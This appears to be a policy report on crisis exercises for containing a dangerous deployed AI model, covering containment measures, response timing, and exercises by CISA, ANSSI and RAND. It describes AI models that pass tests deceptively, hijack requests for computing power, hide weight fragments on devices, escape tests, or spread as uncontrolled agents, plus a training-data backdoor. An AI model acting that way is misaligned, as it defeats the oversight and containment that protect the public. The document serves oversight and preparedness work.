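# Crisis exercises for containing a dangerous deployed AI model

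## What containing a deployed model involves, and what an exercise can test

In an AI crisis exercise, participants rehearse their response to an AI model that turns out to be dangerous when it is already in public use. Governments, research institutes and AI companies now hold such exercises, mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the developers, the companies that train them. People may misuse a model, for example to design a pathogen or attack computer networks. Operators may also lose control of an AI system, meaning that it acts against their intentions and they cannot readily stop it. In both cases, the first job is containment, which covers any step that limits the harm a model can do, from blocking one account to shutting the whole model down.

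Developers' tests before release do not find every danger in a model. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives several reasons. Some dangers appear only when a model interacts with other software or faces determined attackers. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Models can also gain abilities after release, when users connect them to outside tools or find better ways of prompting them. The paper also sets out what a developer could do once a dangerous model is in service, and later work on containment has drawn on it.

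### How a deployed model reaches its users

A language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training. To run the model, an operator loads the weights onto specialised chips in a data centre and passes each request through them, a process called inference. Most people use the model through an app or website. Businesses usually connect their own software to it through a programming interface, or API. A company's help desk software, for example, can send text to the data centre and get text back. The weights stay on the operator's machines. Because every request passes through those machines, the operator can watch for abuse, slow a customer down or refuse to answer.

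The operator of a deployed model is not always its developer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, offered customers access through Bedrock, where Amazon runs the model, or through a platform where Anthropic runs it. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic manages the rate limits on its own platform and AWS manages them on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, model providers cannot enter the accounts in which Bedrock runs their models and do not receive customers' data. Anthropic can therefore act at once against a dangerous user on its own platform, but on Bedrock it would need Amazon's help and might never see the evidence.

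Some customers run a model where its developer cannot reach it. In April 2026 Anthropic told a US appeals court that once the Pentagon had deployed its models, it had no visibility into them and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). Anthropic had a motive to stress this, since the Pentagon was accusing it of interfering in military use of its technology. But if the description is accurate, only the military could shut those copies down in an emergency.

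The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download and run them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor use, limit rates, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, the developer of an open-weight model cannot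 guarantee that users will adopt an update. Users can also switch off any filters that come with the model, or retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests.

Only partial measures are available once people have downloaded an open model. A website that hosts the files can take them down, which makes the model harder to find but doesn't affect existing copies. Cloud companies can do more. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their framework because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable, but noted that most large deployments run on cloud companies' computers. A cloud company could therefore help identify who is running a dangerous model at scale and cut that customer off, though this would miss small copies on private machines. For those, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests indirect signals, such as watching how people abuse comparable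 closed models, but acknowledges that gaps would remain.

### The containment steps, from mildest to most severe

O'Brien and colleagues called their measures "deployment corrections" and sorted them into five groups: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its capabilities, restricting its uses, and shutting it down. They based the surrounding process on a US government guide to handling computer security incidents. The measures are listed below in order of severity, but a developer can combine them as the threat requires and need not follow that order.

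The mildest step is for the developer or reseller that controls an account to suspend it. Only that customer loses service, but the customer may be a company with thousands of users. The provider often cannot tell which user caused the trouble, and suspending the account cuts off all of them. A provider can also restrict access to an allowlist of customers it has already vetted.

Throttling limits how much a model can be used by capping prompts per hour, calls to outside software, or the number of applications built on it. Whoever manages the rate limits can apply it. A person typing questions may barely notice, but an automated service that sends requests all day can stall. In one scenario from *Deployment Corrections*, a company raises its hourly limit and users build autonomous agents on the model, some of which run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old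 limit but exempts emergency services and energy firms that it had approved in advance.

The next option is to disable a capability. The developer can filter out dangerous outputs such as malware or viral genome sequences, remove web browsing, stop customers from fine-tuning the model (training it further for their own purposes), or reduce how much text it can take in at once. Each change breaks the products that rely on that feature. For instance, if the developer reduces the input limit, any longer prompt from a customer's software will fail. Filters are quick to install, but removing the dangerous ability from the model itself takes retraining and a lot of testing. O'Brien and colleagues caution that one common method, training on human feedback, only steers a model away from dangerous answers and leaves the ability in place.

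Rollback replaces the model in service with an earlier version. The developer has to supply that version, and any reseller that runs its own copy has to switch too. Customers keep a working service, though software tuned to the newer model may not work properly. A rollback can fail because the older version has the same fault, in which case the developer has to withdraw it as well. It can also fail because other systems depend so heavily on the new version that nobody can safely remove it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) therefore makes it a design requirement that no such dependency ever forms.

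Suspending access takes the model away from everyone, or from everyone outside an allowlist. The developer can do this on its own platform and resellers on theirs. A government can also force a suspension. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models for all customers after a US export-control directive, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Every product built on the model stops at once unless it can fall back on an older model, ordinary software, or people doing the work by hand. O'Brien and colleagues warned that an interruption could lead to deaths in some industries, and advised developers to agree fallbacks with customers in those industries beforehand and to contact them first. They also observed that suspending access gets harder with time. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model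 Galactica after three days, before many businesses had come to depend on either.

A model that the public cannot reach may still be running, because its developer's staff may be using it or agents may be partway through long tasks. To stop it, whoever operates the machines has to end the processes or cut the power to that part of the data centre. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates this as relatively straightforward technically, provided the system is confined to data centres. Cutting the power to shared equipment would also interrupt other customers' unrelated work.

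The last step is to secure the weights so that nobody can steal them or restart the model without permission. Everyone who holds a copy has to take part, including business partners, so *Deployment Corrections* recommends contracts that oblige partners to follow the developer's decisions. Customers have already lost the service by this point. If the developer also deletes the weights, it gives up the chance to restore the model and to examine what went wrong.

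Later work has mostly refined this list or applied it to policy. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), made it one layer in a wider set of defences. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes similar escalating steps for companies that host models: limit a customer's request rate, suspend the customer, retire a version, close the platform. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, uses the phrase "graduated deployment-corrections framework". Companies have adopted the vocabulary in their policies more readily than the detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that provides for rollback and, as a last resort, "full market removal", and criticises the policy for not specifying what would trigger a withdrawal or a pause in development.

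### Four tasks and the time they take

Responding to a dangerous model involves four tasks: detecting the danger, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision, and verifying that it worked. Another scenario in *Deployment Corrections* shows all four in one night. Between one and two in the morning, about 15 per cent of a model's answers become irrelevant to the questions. Customers mark the answers as unsatisfactory, and once those marks pass 3 per cent, an automatic limit closes the model to all but a few essential users. Those users still receive irrelevant answers, so the partial closure has not fixed the problem. By five, analysts conclude that something is tampering with requests. Because the chief executive and the head of security are asleep, the duty team's leader consults the written plan and orders a full shutdown. The model itself turns out to have been hijacking other users'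 requests to gain computing power.

The team leader could act because the plan gave them that authority in advance. O'Brien and colleagues compare this kind of arrangement to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line may pull to stop the line, but they decline to recommend who should hold that power at an AI company.

Exposure time is the time from the start of the danger until somebody confirms containment. It is the sum of the four tasks:

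exposure time = detection + decision + execution + verification

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a model starts to assist attackers at a steady 50 harmful uses an hour. The developer takes 36 hours to notice, 20 to decide, 2 to suspend access and 6 to check that every route to the model is closed. Exposure time is 64 hours, and up to 3,200 harmful uses fall within it. (If the suspension worked first time the true figure is 2,900, but nobody knows that until the check is complete.)

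If the developer had a switch that worked instantly, exposure time would fall to 62 hours and harmful uses to 3,100, a reduction of about 3 per cent. Halving the detection time would prevent 900 harmful uses, or 28 per cent, and halving the decision time would prevent 500. If the rate of harm grew instead of holding steady, every hour would matter more, but the three changes would rank in the same order. With harmful uses doubling every 12 hours, the instant switch would prevent about 11 per cent of them, and halving the detection time would prevent about two thirds.

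A mild step taken early can prevent more harmful uses than a fast switch. If the developer throttled the model immediately after noticing the problem, and this cut the rate of harmful use to a tenth, the remaining 28 hours would add 140 harmful uses instead of 1,400.

The example assumes an incident that unfolds over days, but some failures are far quicker. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. People cannot detect a failure like that and decide what to do in time, so the system has to restrict itself automatically. But if the automatic triggers fire too easily, the developer will cut off customers unnecessarily, and staff who see too many false alarms will stop treating alarms as emergencies.

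### When control is costly or impossible to regain

All of this assumes that somebody can still bring the model under control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts from cases where that is in doubt. It takes its definition of "loss of control" from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". This definition is narrower than the usual one and describes a more serious situation.

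If regaining control is extremely costly, responders need a plan, which Gruetzemacher divides into two parts. Containment halts the incident, and neutralization then removes the threat. Neutralization has to come before anyone lifts the containment because an AI system might, for example, have hidden pieces of its weights on thousands of household devices, ready to reassemble once networks came back. If regaining control is impossible, a response plan can't help, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. Gruetzemacher's examples include power stations with a physical shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass, and robots that stop working unless people keep renewing their authorisation. These safeguards are meant to turn impossible cases into costly ones.

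Gruetzemacher splits the costly cases again by cause. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems interact too fast or too tightly for people to oversee them, and an automatic circuit breaker, like those that halt share trading in a crash, can separate them. In an adversarial loss of control, a system works against its operators. Officials then need a series of increasingly severe measures, and they should keep each one in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone. Class 0 measures, which include most of what a developer can do alone, disrupt no more than a single data centre. Class 1 measures restrict networks or whole cloud regions. In Class 2, officials shut down power or industrial production and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

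The framework leaves out detection and verification. Gruetzemacher adds that a response should still succeed when both work badly. This is hard to accept, because those two tasks take up 42 of the 64 hours in the invented example. The framework also depends on detection, since circuit breakers and escalation suit different incidents and responders have to know which kind they face. Gruetzemacher lists this among the paper's limitations.

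### What each kind of exercise can measure

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for both tabletop and operational exercises on AI incidents such as model theft. The two types of exercise can measure very different things.

In a tabletop exercise, participants say what they would do as a scenario unfolds, but they don't operate any systems. A facilitator moves the scenario along with injects, which are new pieces of information such as a news report or a call from a minister. A wargame adds opponents, whose moves change what happens next. For example, if the defenders close one route to a model, the attacking team may switch to another. In a drill, people carry out the procedure on real systems or copies of them, so that observers can time and check it. Drills can be announced to staff beforehand or run unannounced. In an unannounced drill, the organisers plant a harmless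 sign of trouble and wait for someone to notice.

| Exercise | Detect | Decide | Execute | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | No: the facilitator announces the danger | Partly: who decides and on what grounds, but not how long it would take | No | No |
| Wargame | Slightly: whether players notice an opponent's moves | Yes, under pressure, though on the game's clock | No: the rules or an umpire settle the result | No |
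| Announced drill | No: staff are waiting for the alarm | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Unannounced drill | Yes, for the planted sign | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The unannounced drill measures the most and is the hardest to arrange. Suspending a deployed model would break customers' products, so a company would probably run the final steps on a copy. The copy may lack the resellers and dependent software that make a deployed model hard to suspend. The drill also tests detection only for the kind of problem the organisers chose to plant.

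Organisers of any of these exercises can write an after-action report on what the exercise showed and what needs fixing. The exercise's format limits what the report can cover. For the company in the invented example, a tabletop exercise would examine the 20 hours spent deciding, and an announced drill would time the 8 hours of execution and verification, but neither would cover the 36 hours before anyone noticed.

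## Exercises run by cybersecurity agencies in the United States and France

Cybersecurity agencies in the United States and France were among the first public bodies to hold AI crisis exercises. Both ran tabletop exercises about cyberattacks, in which players had to deal with a compromised AI system. The exercises addressed only parts of the separate problem of withdrawing a model that is itself dangerous.

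### CISA's two exercises in 2024

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect US government networks and critical infrastructure such as power grids. On 13 June 2024 it held a four-hour tabletop exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. CISA described it as the federal government's first such exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts took part, from companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Palantir and from government bodies including the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Defense. According to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*, 15 companies attended, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand sent observers.

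Some of these companies would have to act together to withdraw a deployed model: OpenAI as a developer, and Microsoft and Amazon as resellers. CISA named 13 of the companies and left two unnamed. Anthropic, Google and Meta were not among those named, so at most two of them took part.

One aim of the exercise was to work out what counts as an AI incident. Clayton Romans, who helped lead CISA's partnership with industry, told CyberScoop that an incident could put the AI system itself in jeopardy, or another system that an AI had created. Both descriptions are about protecting the AI or something it made, so neither clearly covers a case where a model gives a customer working instructions for an attack, with no intruder and no malfunction.

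CISA kept the scenario confidential at the time, which Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* described as standard practice for tabletop exercises. The exercise had three modules, and Romans told Axios that it explored "threats we are seeing now". In CISA's press release, a vice president of the security company Palo Alto Networks called the exercise an opportunity to simulate "the compromise of a critical AI system".

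CISA later posted the first scenario on its web page about the series, *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. As of September 2025, the page had neither the second scenario nor an after-action report on either exercise. Of the four objectives listed there, three were wholly or partly about sharing information, and the fourth was to examine how companies respond to "a multistage AI incident". The companies may have discussed their shutdown procedures as part of the fourth objective, but the page does not record what they said.

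Officials claimed modest results. Romans told Axios that the exercise had helped CISA learn whom to contact at each company in an AI incident, and had helped the companies learn whom to contact in government. Knowing whom to contact is useful, and a tabletop exercise can teach it. If a cloud company notices a problem with a model and knows whom to call at the developer, the developer may find out hours sooner.

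Contacts only help if people are willing to use them. Lucas, who works in AI security and supported the programme, praised the exercise in *Thoughts* and wanted more like it, but thought that "information sharing" was too broad a problem to solve as a whole. Such a group includes companies that are one another's customers, competitors and suppliers, and a company may view the Department of Justice differently from the Department of Defense. Companies may already have enough channels but judge that sharing is riskier than staying silent. Lucas suggested asking what each participant lacks and what would make it worthwhile for the others to supply it.

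This objection is even stronger when the model itself is the danger. A company that reports a dangerous ability in its own product may lose customers, face lawsuits or be ordered to withdraw the product, whereas a company that reports a break-in is the victim of a crime. An exercise about hacked AI systems lets participants practise reporting a break-in, which is the easier of the two.

Scale AI, an AI data company, hosted the second exercise later in 2024. CISA brought in critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their work, and they tested a draft playbook for AI incidents together with AI companies. Operators like these have the most to lose from a sudden shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to agree on fallbacks with such customers in advance, but CISA's objectives for the series don't mention fallbacks.

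CISA published the finished *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. Romans had said it would set out how companies, US agencies and foreign partners would coordinate their response to AI incidents. Testing a draft is a good use of a tabletop exercise, because players can find a missing contact or an ambiguous instruction without touching a computer. The series page does not include the draft, so it is hard to judge how much the exercise improved the playbook. Even with a plan for coordinating organisations, each operator still has to work out how to take its own model offline.

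### US exercises and guidance since the playbook

CISA promised regular updates when it released the playbook, but it does not appear to have published a revised version since, or to have announced a third exercise in the series. It may have held exercises privately. In *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October that CISA had set a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities while it rebuilt after staffing cuts.

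A week later, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was missing from public discussions about the White House's new AI task force. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators, whom CISA had included in its second exercise. A bill before Congress would nonetheless give CISA shutdown powers over AI.

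In July 2026, US representatives took part in their own tabletop exercise about a crisis over Taiwan and weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on US infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). The simulated attackers used AI, so containing a model would help only if they relied on one that an American company could switch off.

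CISA's other recent work on AI has been written guidance. In May 2026, CISA and the NSA issued advice on adopting AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own (CISA, 2026). They issued it with the four foreign agencies that had observed the first exercise.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) comes much closer to the problem of a dangerous model. The standards institute NIST wrote it with the NSA and CISA after a summer in which several companies' models escaped from tests and broke into outside systems. It uses the government's new term for advanced AI, "super intelligence", and defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's controls. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. This definition treats the AI system as the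 source of the threat, whereas Romans had described AI systems in 2024 as things under threat.

The guidance lists ten practices, including shutting down undesired activity and verifying containment before letting an agent resume work. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies want companies to write "shut down policies" that govern when a model or test should go offline, and want senior executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

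All of this is voluntary, and the agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. They say only that it "may also apply" to those who deploy them. The definition also leaves out deliberate misuse. If a customer directs a deployed model to attack a hospital, the model is following instructions, so this isn't a control incident. It isn't clearly an AI incident in Romans's sense either, because nobody has attacked the AI system. Yet such misuse is one of the main reasons a developer might need to restrict a model quickly.

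### The French exercise at the AI Action Summit

ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, ran a crisis exercise with the French cybersecurity centre Campus Cyber on 11 February 2025, the second and final day of the international AI Action Summit that France hosted. According to *AI & Cyber* (2025), ANSSI's account of the lessons, the exercise brought together about 200 professionals of 20 nationalities and 50 facilitators and observers, involving some 70 companies.

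ANSSI held the exercise because it believed AI experts and cybersecurity experts did not work together enough. The organisers therefore spread experts from each field evenly across several crisis rooms. Each room had two facilitators, one expert in crisis management and one in AI security.

The scenario revolves around a fictional AI supplier with two products. One is an open-source office assistant that summarises email and searches documents. The other is a proprietary model that the supplier adapts for individual customers, including an airport that uses it to analyse footage from security cameras. Two unconnected groups of attackers exploit the two products. The facilitators' briefing, also titled *AI & Cyber* (2025), sets out three phases:

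1. A state-sponsored group breaks into the supplier's network and tampers with the data used to train the proprietary model. This plants a backdoor, a hidden flaw that has no visible effect until the attackers set it off. The players see none of this.
2. Researchers make public a vulnerability in the office assistant. Opportunistic attackers use it to extract confidential information from several companies, including a fictional financial firm, Novatrade Capital.
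3. The stolen data appears online. Meanwhile, the state-sponsored group triggers the backdoor by means of an image, and the camera system at the fictional Northgate International Airport starts to behave erratically. It eventually causes a false alarm, and the airport evacuates.

The scenario spanned one afternoon, and the facilitators revealed it through a series of injects. The players had 11 sets of questions to discuss. Some were about detection, such as which signs would alert an organisation that someone was exploiting its AI system, and how it would search past data for an earlier attack. Others were about what the players would do first, whom they would notify, how they would assess the effect on important customers, and whether the crisis called for a different strategy because it involved AI. The question closest to containment was what emergency measures they would take to isolate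 and secure the affected environment.

As in any tabletop exercise, players discussed detection without testing whether they could do it. In the second phase, the storyline included an alert from CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency team, which a real victim might not receive. None of the questions covered how players would confirm that containment had worked, or when the supplier should withdraw a model from all its customers.

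After the summit, ANSSI said it would publish the lessons, and it did so in September 2025. It also released the scenario, questions and facilitators' materials in English so that other organisations could run the exercise. CISA had put considerably less on its series page by then.

The participants identified eight problems, including the growing number of suppliers behind an AI system, the difficulty of finding faults in an opaque model, and uncertainty about whether the supplier or the customer is responsible when something goes wrong. Their recommendations fall under governance, protection, defence and resilience, and much of the advice would apply to any computer system. ANSSI stressed that an AI system is first of all an information system and that an organisation's existing crisis arrangements apply to it in full. Lucas reacted similarly to the American exercise, doubting that AI incidents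 were very different from other cybersecurity incidents.

Several recommendations would nonetheless help with a dangerous model:

- **Replacement.** Retraining a faulty model is expensive, so an organisation may need to swap in another model temporarily or adjust particular parameters. The swap only works if it has a suitable substitute ready.
- **Manual fallbacks.** Continuity plans should cover AI systems, and should set out how staff would carry out critical processes without them. An organisation should also know which critical processes depend on AI.
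- **Detection.** Operators should watch for changes in a model's behaviour, such as a drifting rate of false alarms. At the airport, that might have given staff a warning before the evacuation.
- **Records.** Operators should keep structured logs, including of a model's written reasoning, so that investigators can work out afterwards why it behaved abnormally.
- **Limits on autonomy.** Organisations should restrict automatic decisions in critical settings. If a person had to confirm an alarm before the airport evacuated, a faulty model would do less damage.

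These are reasonable suggestions, but they are weak evidence of how well anyone would respond. ANSSI described the points and possible solutions raised in discussion as the essential result of the exercise. Its account gives headline figures for participants, nationalities and press articles (57), but not the decisions that each crisis room reached. Several rooms worked in parallel, so ANSSI could have compared how many would have switched off the airport's model, after which inject, and on whose authority. That comparison would have been much more informative about the decision to contain a model than a list of good practices. ANSSI also noted that the recommendations commit neither the participants nor the organisers, so they are not evidence that any company changed its plans.

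### How close the exercises came to withdrawing a dangerous model

The airport scenario comes closest to an exercise in containing a dangerous deployed model. By the third phase the camera model is causing harm, and somebody has to decide whether to keep it running. The decision is fairly simple for the airport because it can turn off the automated analysis and have staff watch the screens.

The supplier has a harder task. If it used the same poisoned data in models for other customers, it would have to warn them all and perhaps suspend every affected version. Rolling back to an older version might not remove the backdoor, because the attackers were inside the supplier's network before the exercise began. The supplier would have to find out when the tampering started before rolling back.

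The office assistant is an open model, so the supplier cannot make users install a fix. ANSSI's participants partly recognised this problem, noting that users of open-source models need to follow security alerts and apply fixes quickly. But they were discussing a vulnerability that users would want to repair. If the model itself were dangerous because it could help criminals, they would have no reason to install the fix.

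Both French scenarios also have an attacker, which makes the aim of the response easier to agree on. In an ordinary cyberattack, the defenders isolate the affected system, remove the intruder and restore service. ANSSI's resilience advice likewise emphasises keeping essential functions running and recovering quickly. If the danger comes from the model's own abilities or behaviour, there may be no intruder to remove, and restoring the model brings the danger back. The developer must then decide how long customers can go without the model and what evidence would justify turning it on again.

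The American exercises may have covered some of this privately. CISA's published objectives suggest a similar emphasis on attacks and information sharing, and they do not mention withdrawing a model. The first exercise included a developer and two large cloud companies, so CISA had at least some of the right people to test a withdrawal.

A fairly small change to the French scenario would cover the missing decision. The organisers could remove the state-sponsored group and have the supplier discover that its proprietary model behaves dangerously even though nobody has tampered with it. Hundreds of customers would depend on the model, and a repair would take weeks. The players would then have to decide who can suspend the model for everyone, which customers to warn first, what those customers should use instead, and how to check that no copy is still running. Because ANSSI has released its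 materials, any developer or agency could make that change and run the exercise.

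## RAND's exercises on a cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents

Unlike the French scenario, in which people attack AI systems, RAND's exercise involves a worldwide cyberattack by AI systems that nobody controls. RAND is a US research organisation that studies public policy and national security. The players acted as the most senior US security officials and had to advise the president during the attack. RAND called the scenario Robot Insurgency and ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) reported the results that October in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*.

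### The Day After method

RAND based the exercise on a format it calls "The Day After", which it first used to study the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1995 it applied the format to computer attacks, using an imagined war with Iran over Saudi Arabia. According to its *Strategic Information Warfare*, RAND ran that exercise six times in five months, revising it along the way. People from the telecommunications and information systems industries took part.

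The 2025 version is a two-hour tabletop exercise for ten to sixteen players and requires no preparation. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where the heads of the main US departments and agencies decide what to advise the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. Players represent the interests of their post but don't have to imitate any real official.

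The exercise has two turns. In each, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions. The players then discuss courses of action drafted by their imaginary staffs and recommend one. After the second turn, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first decisions. In some sessions, the players also "backcast", or work out what the government should have done before the crisis began.

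Notetakers record the discussion, including needs that players imply but don't state. RAND analysts who watched the session then search the notes for the judgments that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the "playbooks" (plans for particular emergencies) that should be written.

RAND kept the format short so that it could repeat it with many different groups. But thirteen players sharing two hours would have about nine minutes each to speak, even without briefings. A meeting this short can bring out what officials would want to know, but it leaves them little time to work through how to shut anything down.

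According to Girven, a member of RAND's team, the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. Robot Insurgency accounts for about 100 of those hours. Later reports cover other scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes better biological surveillance, among other measures, and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption. On its page *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND now puts the total number of sessions in the hundreds. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes using the same method with senior officials in Europe.

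### Who took part

Fifty people played Robot Insurgency. Seventeen were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts, mostly from RAND or other research organisations.

| Participants | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 | Exercise 3 | Exercise 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals (the most senior officials) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
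| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

The groups differed greatly in government experience. Everyone in the fourth exercise had worked in government, while the third had one official and nine junior analysts. Any point that Smith and colleagues report from all four exercises therefore came up among officials as well as analysts. They don't identify the exercises when a point came up in only one or two, so it may reflect the views of people who have never had to make such a decision.

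RAND looked first for officials whose offices dealt with AI, then widened the search to other agencies with national security duties. It invited people from the Departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. The former officials included deputy secretaries from several administrations.

All the roles were government posts, and the outside analysts came from universities and think tanks, so no one represented an AI developer. Players pointed out that AI expertise is concentrated in private companies, but they had no company to ask. In a real crisis, the committee would probably telephone the leading developers within hours. A developer might report that one of its models was behaving oddly, explain what would break if it suspended the model, or refuse to suspend it without a legal order. The exercise couldn't test how officials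 would handle any of those answers. The participants in RAND's 1995 exercise were better suited to testing this.

### The scenario

The scenario takes place in late 2025 or early 2026. In the first turn, the players learn that a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers have struck "cyber-physical" systems, in which computers control machinery: self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the equipment that runs water and power supplies. A fictional intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the players have to decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

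In the second turn, set a week later, the players receive confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through cyber-physical systems worldwide and have begun to take control of factories. No one controls them, their motives are unknown, and they don't communicate.

The exercises therefore don't test whether players can detect the danger. Players learn of it from the deaths, and learn who is responsible from a later briefing. By the time the committee first meets, the problem is already far too large for one developer to solve by suspending one model.

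Even in the second turn, players wanted expert analysis of the agents, including a way to find out where they came from and who owned them. The answer would greatly affect containment. If the agents rely on a model running on a company's servers, the company could cut them all off by suspending the model, but if they carry copies of an open-weight model or of stolen weights, somebody has to find and stop each copy.

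### Why attribution decided the response

In every run, the players' preferred response depended on attribution (establishing who or what caused the attack), and the possible answers called for incompatible responses.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | What it meant for relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Confrontation |
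| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | China's participation desirable |
| Uncontrolled AI agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Rapid cooperation essential |

The United States could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan while asking China to help lock down the world's networks. A wrong judgment about China's role would also be hard to undo. Officials who wrongly blamed China would risk a war and lose a partner they needed against the agents, while officials who wrongly cleared it might share defensive plans with the attacker.

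Waiting for proof is also risky, because the agents may spread in the meantime. If, for illustration, the number of systems they occupied doubled every day, they would occupy 128 times as many after the scenario's week of uncertainty. This delay is the part of exposure time between detection and decision, when officials know that something is wrong but not what kind of problem it is.

Players therefore wanted the government to invest in rapid analysis of attacks that involve AI. They also wanted to be able to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Knowing who owns an agent isn't enough to do this, since it might belong to a Chinese company without the Chinese government having ordered the attack.

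Every group discussed attribution, which is unsurprising because RAND concealed the attacker in the first turn and made handling that uncertainty one of the players' decisions. The more informative result is that players found the responses to different suspects mutually exclusive. This gives a reason to invest in attribution as well as general preparedness, which would not be true if every suspect called for the same response.

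Players also feared further attacks. In all four runs they asked what might happen in the next few days, and their uncertainty made them more inclined to take aggressive and preventive action, even if it was itself disruptive. They wanted to act quickly at home, although the same lack of information was a reason for patience over China. They worried that hostile governments would exploit the confusion and asked for ways to deter them.

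### Steps that make sense whoever is responsible

Some measures did not depend on attribution. The players called them "no-regret" responses:

- strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets, particularly command and communications;
- isolate data centres that may be compromised;
- plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

This may be the report's most useful idea for anyone writing a containment plan. A government that prepares such measures can start them on the first day and determine blame later. Like throttling a suspect model while its developer investigates, they slow the harm during the hours or days that the decision takes.

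A "no-regret" measure is appropriate whichever suspect is responsible, but it can still do harm. Isolating a data centre would cut off every hospital, bank and business that uses it, and might achieve nothing if the attackers were elsewhere. China might also see a sudden strengthening of US military communications as preparation for war. Officials would need to know beforehand what harm each measure could do. The players said they did not know, and asked for estimates of how emergency steps would affect the economy and society.

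### Acting on an uncertain warning

Participants in Robot Insurgency know there is an emergency but not who the attacker is. In a simulation by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, participants started with less information. The institute held it in Washington on 8 April 2025, alongside a symposium on emerging technologies at Johns Hopkins University. After hearing about the institute's research on AI risks, participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI lab.

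The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) says the scenario later added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and a possible Chinese discovery of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people at every intellectual task. Participants played US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors including China. They had to decide whether to believe the intelligence, what response would be proportionate, how to contain the problem, and what the law and ethics allowed.

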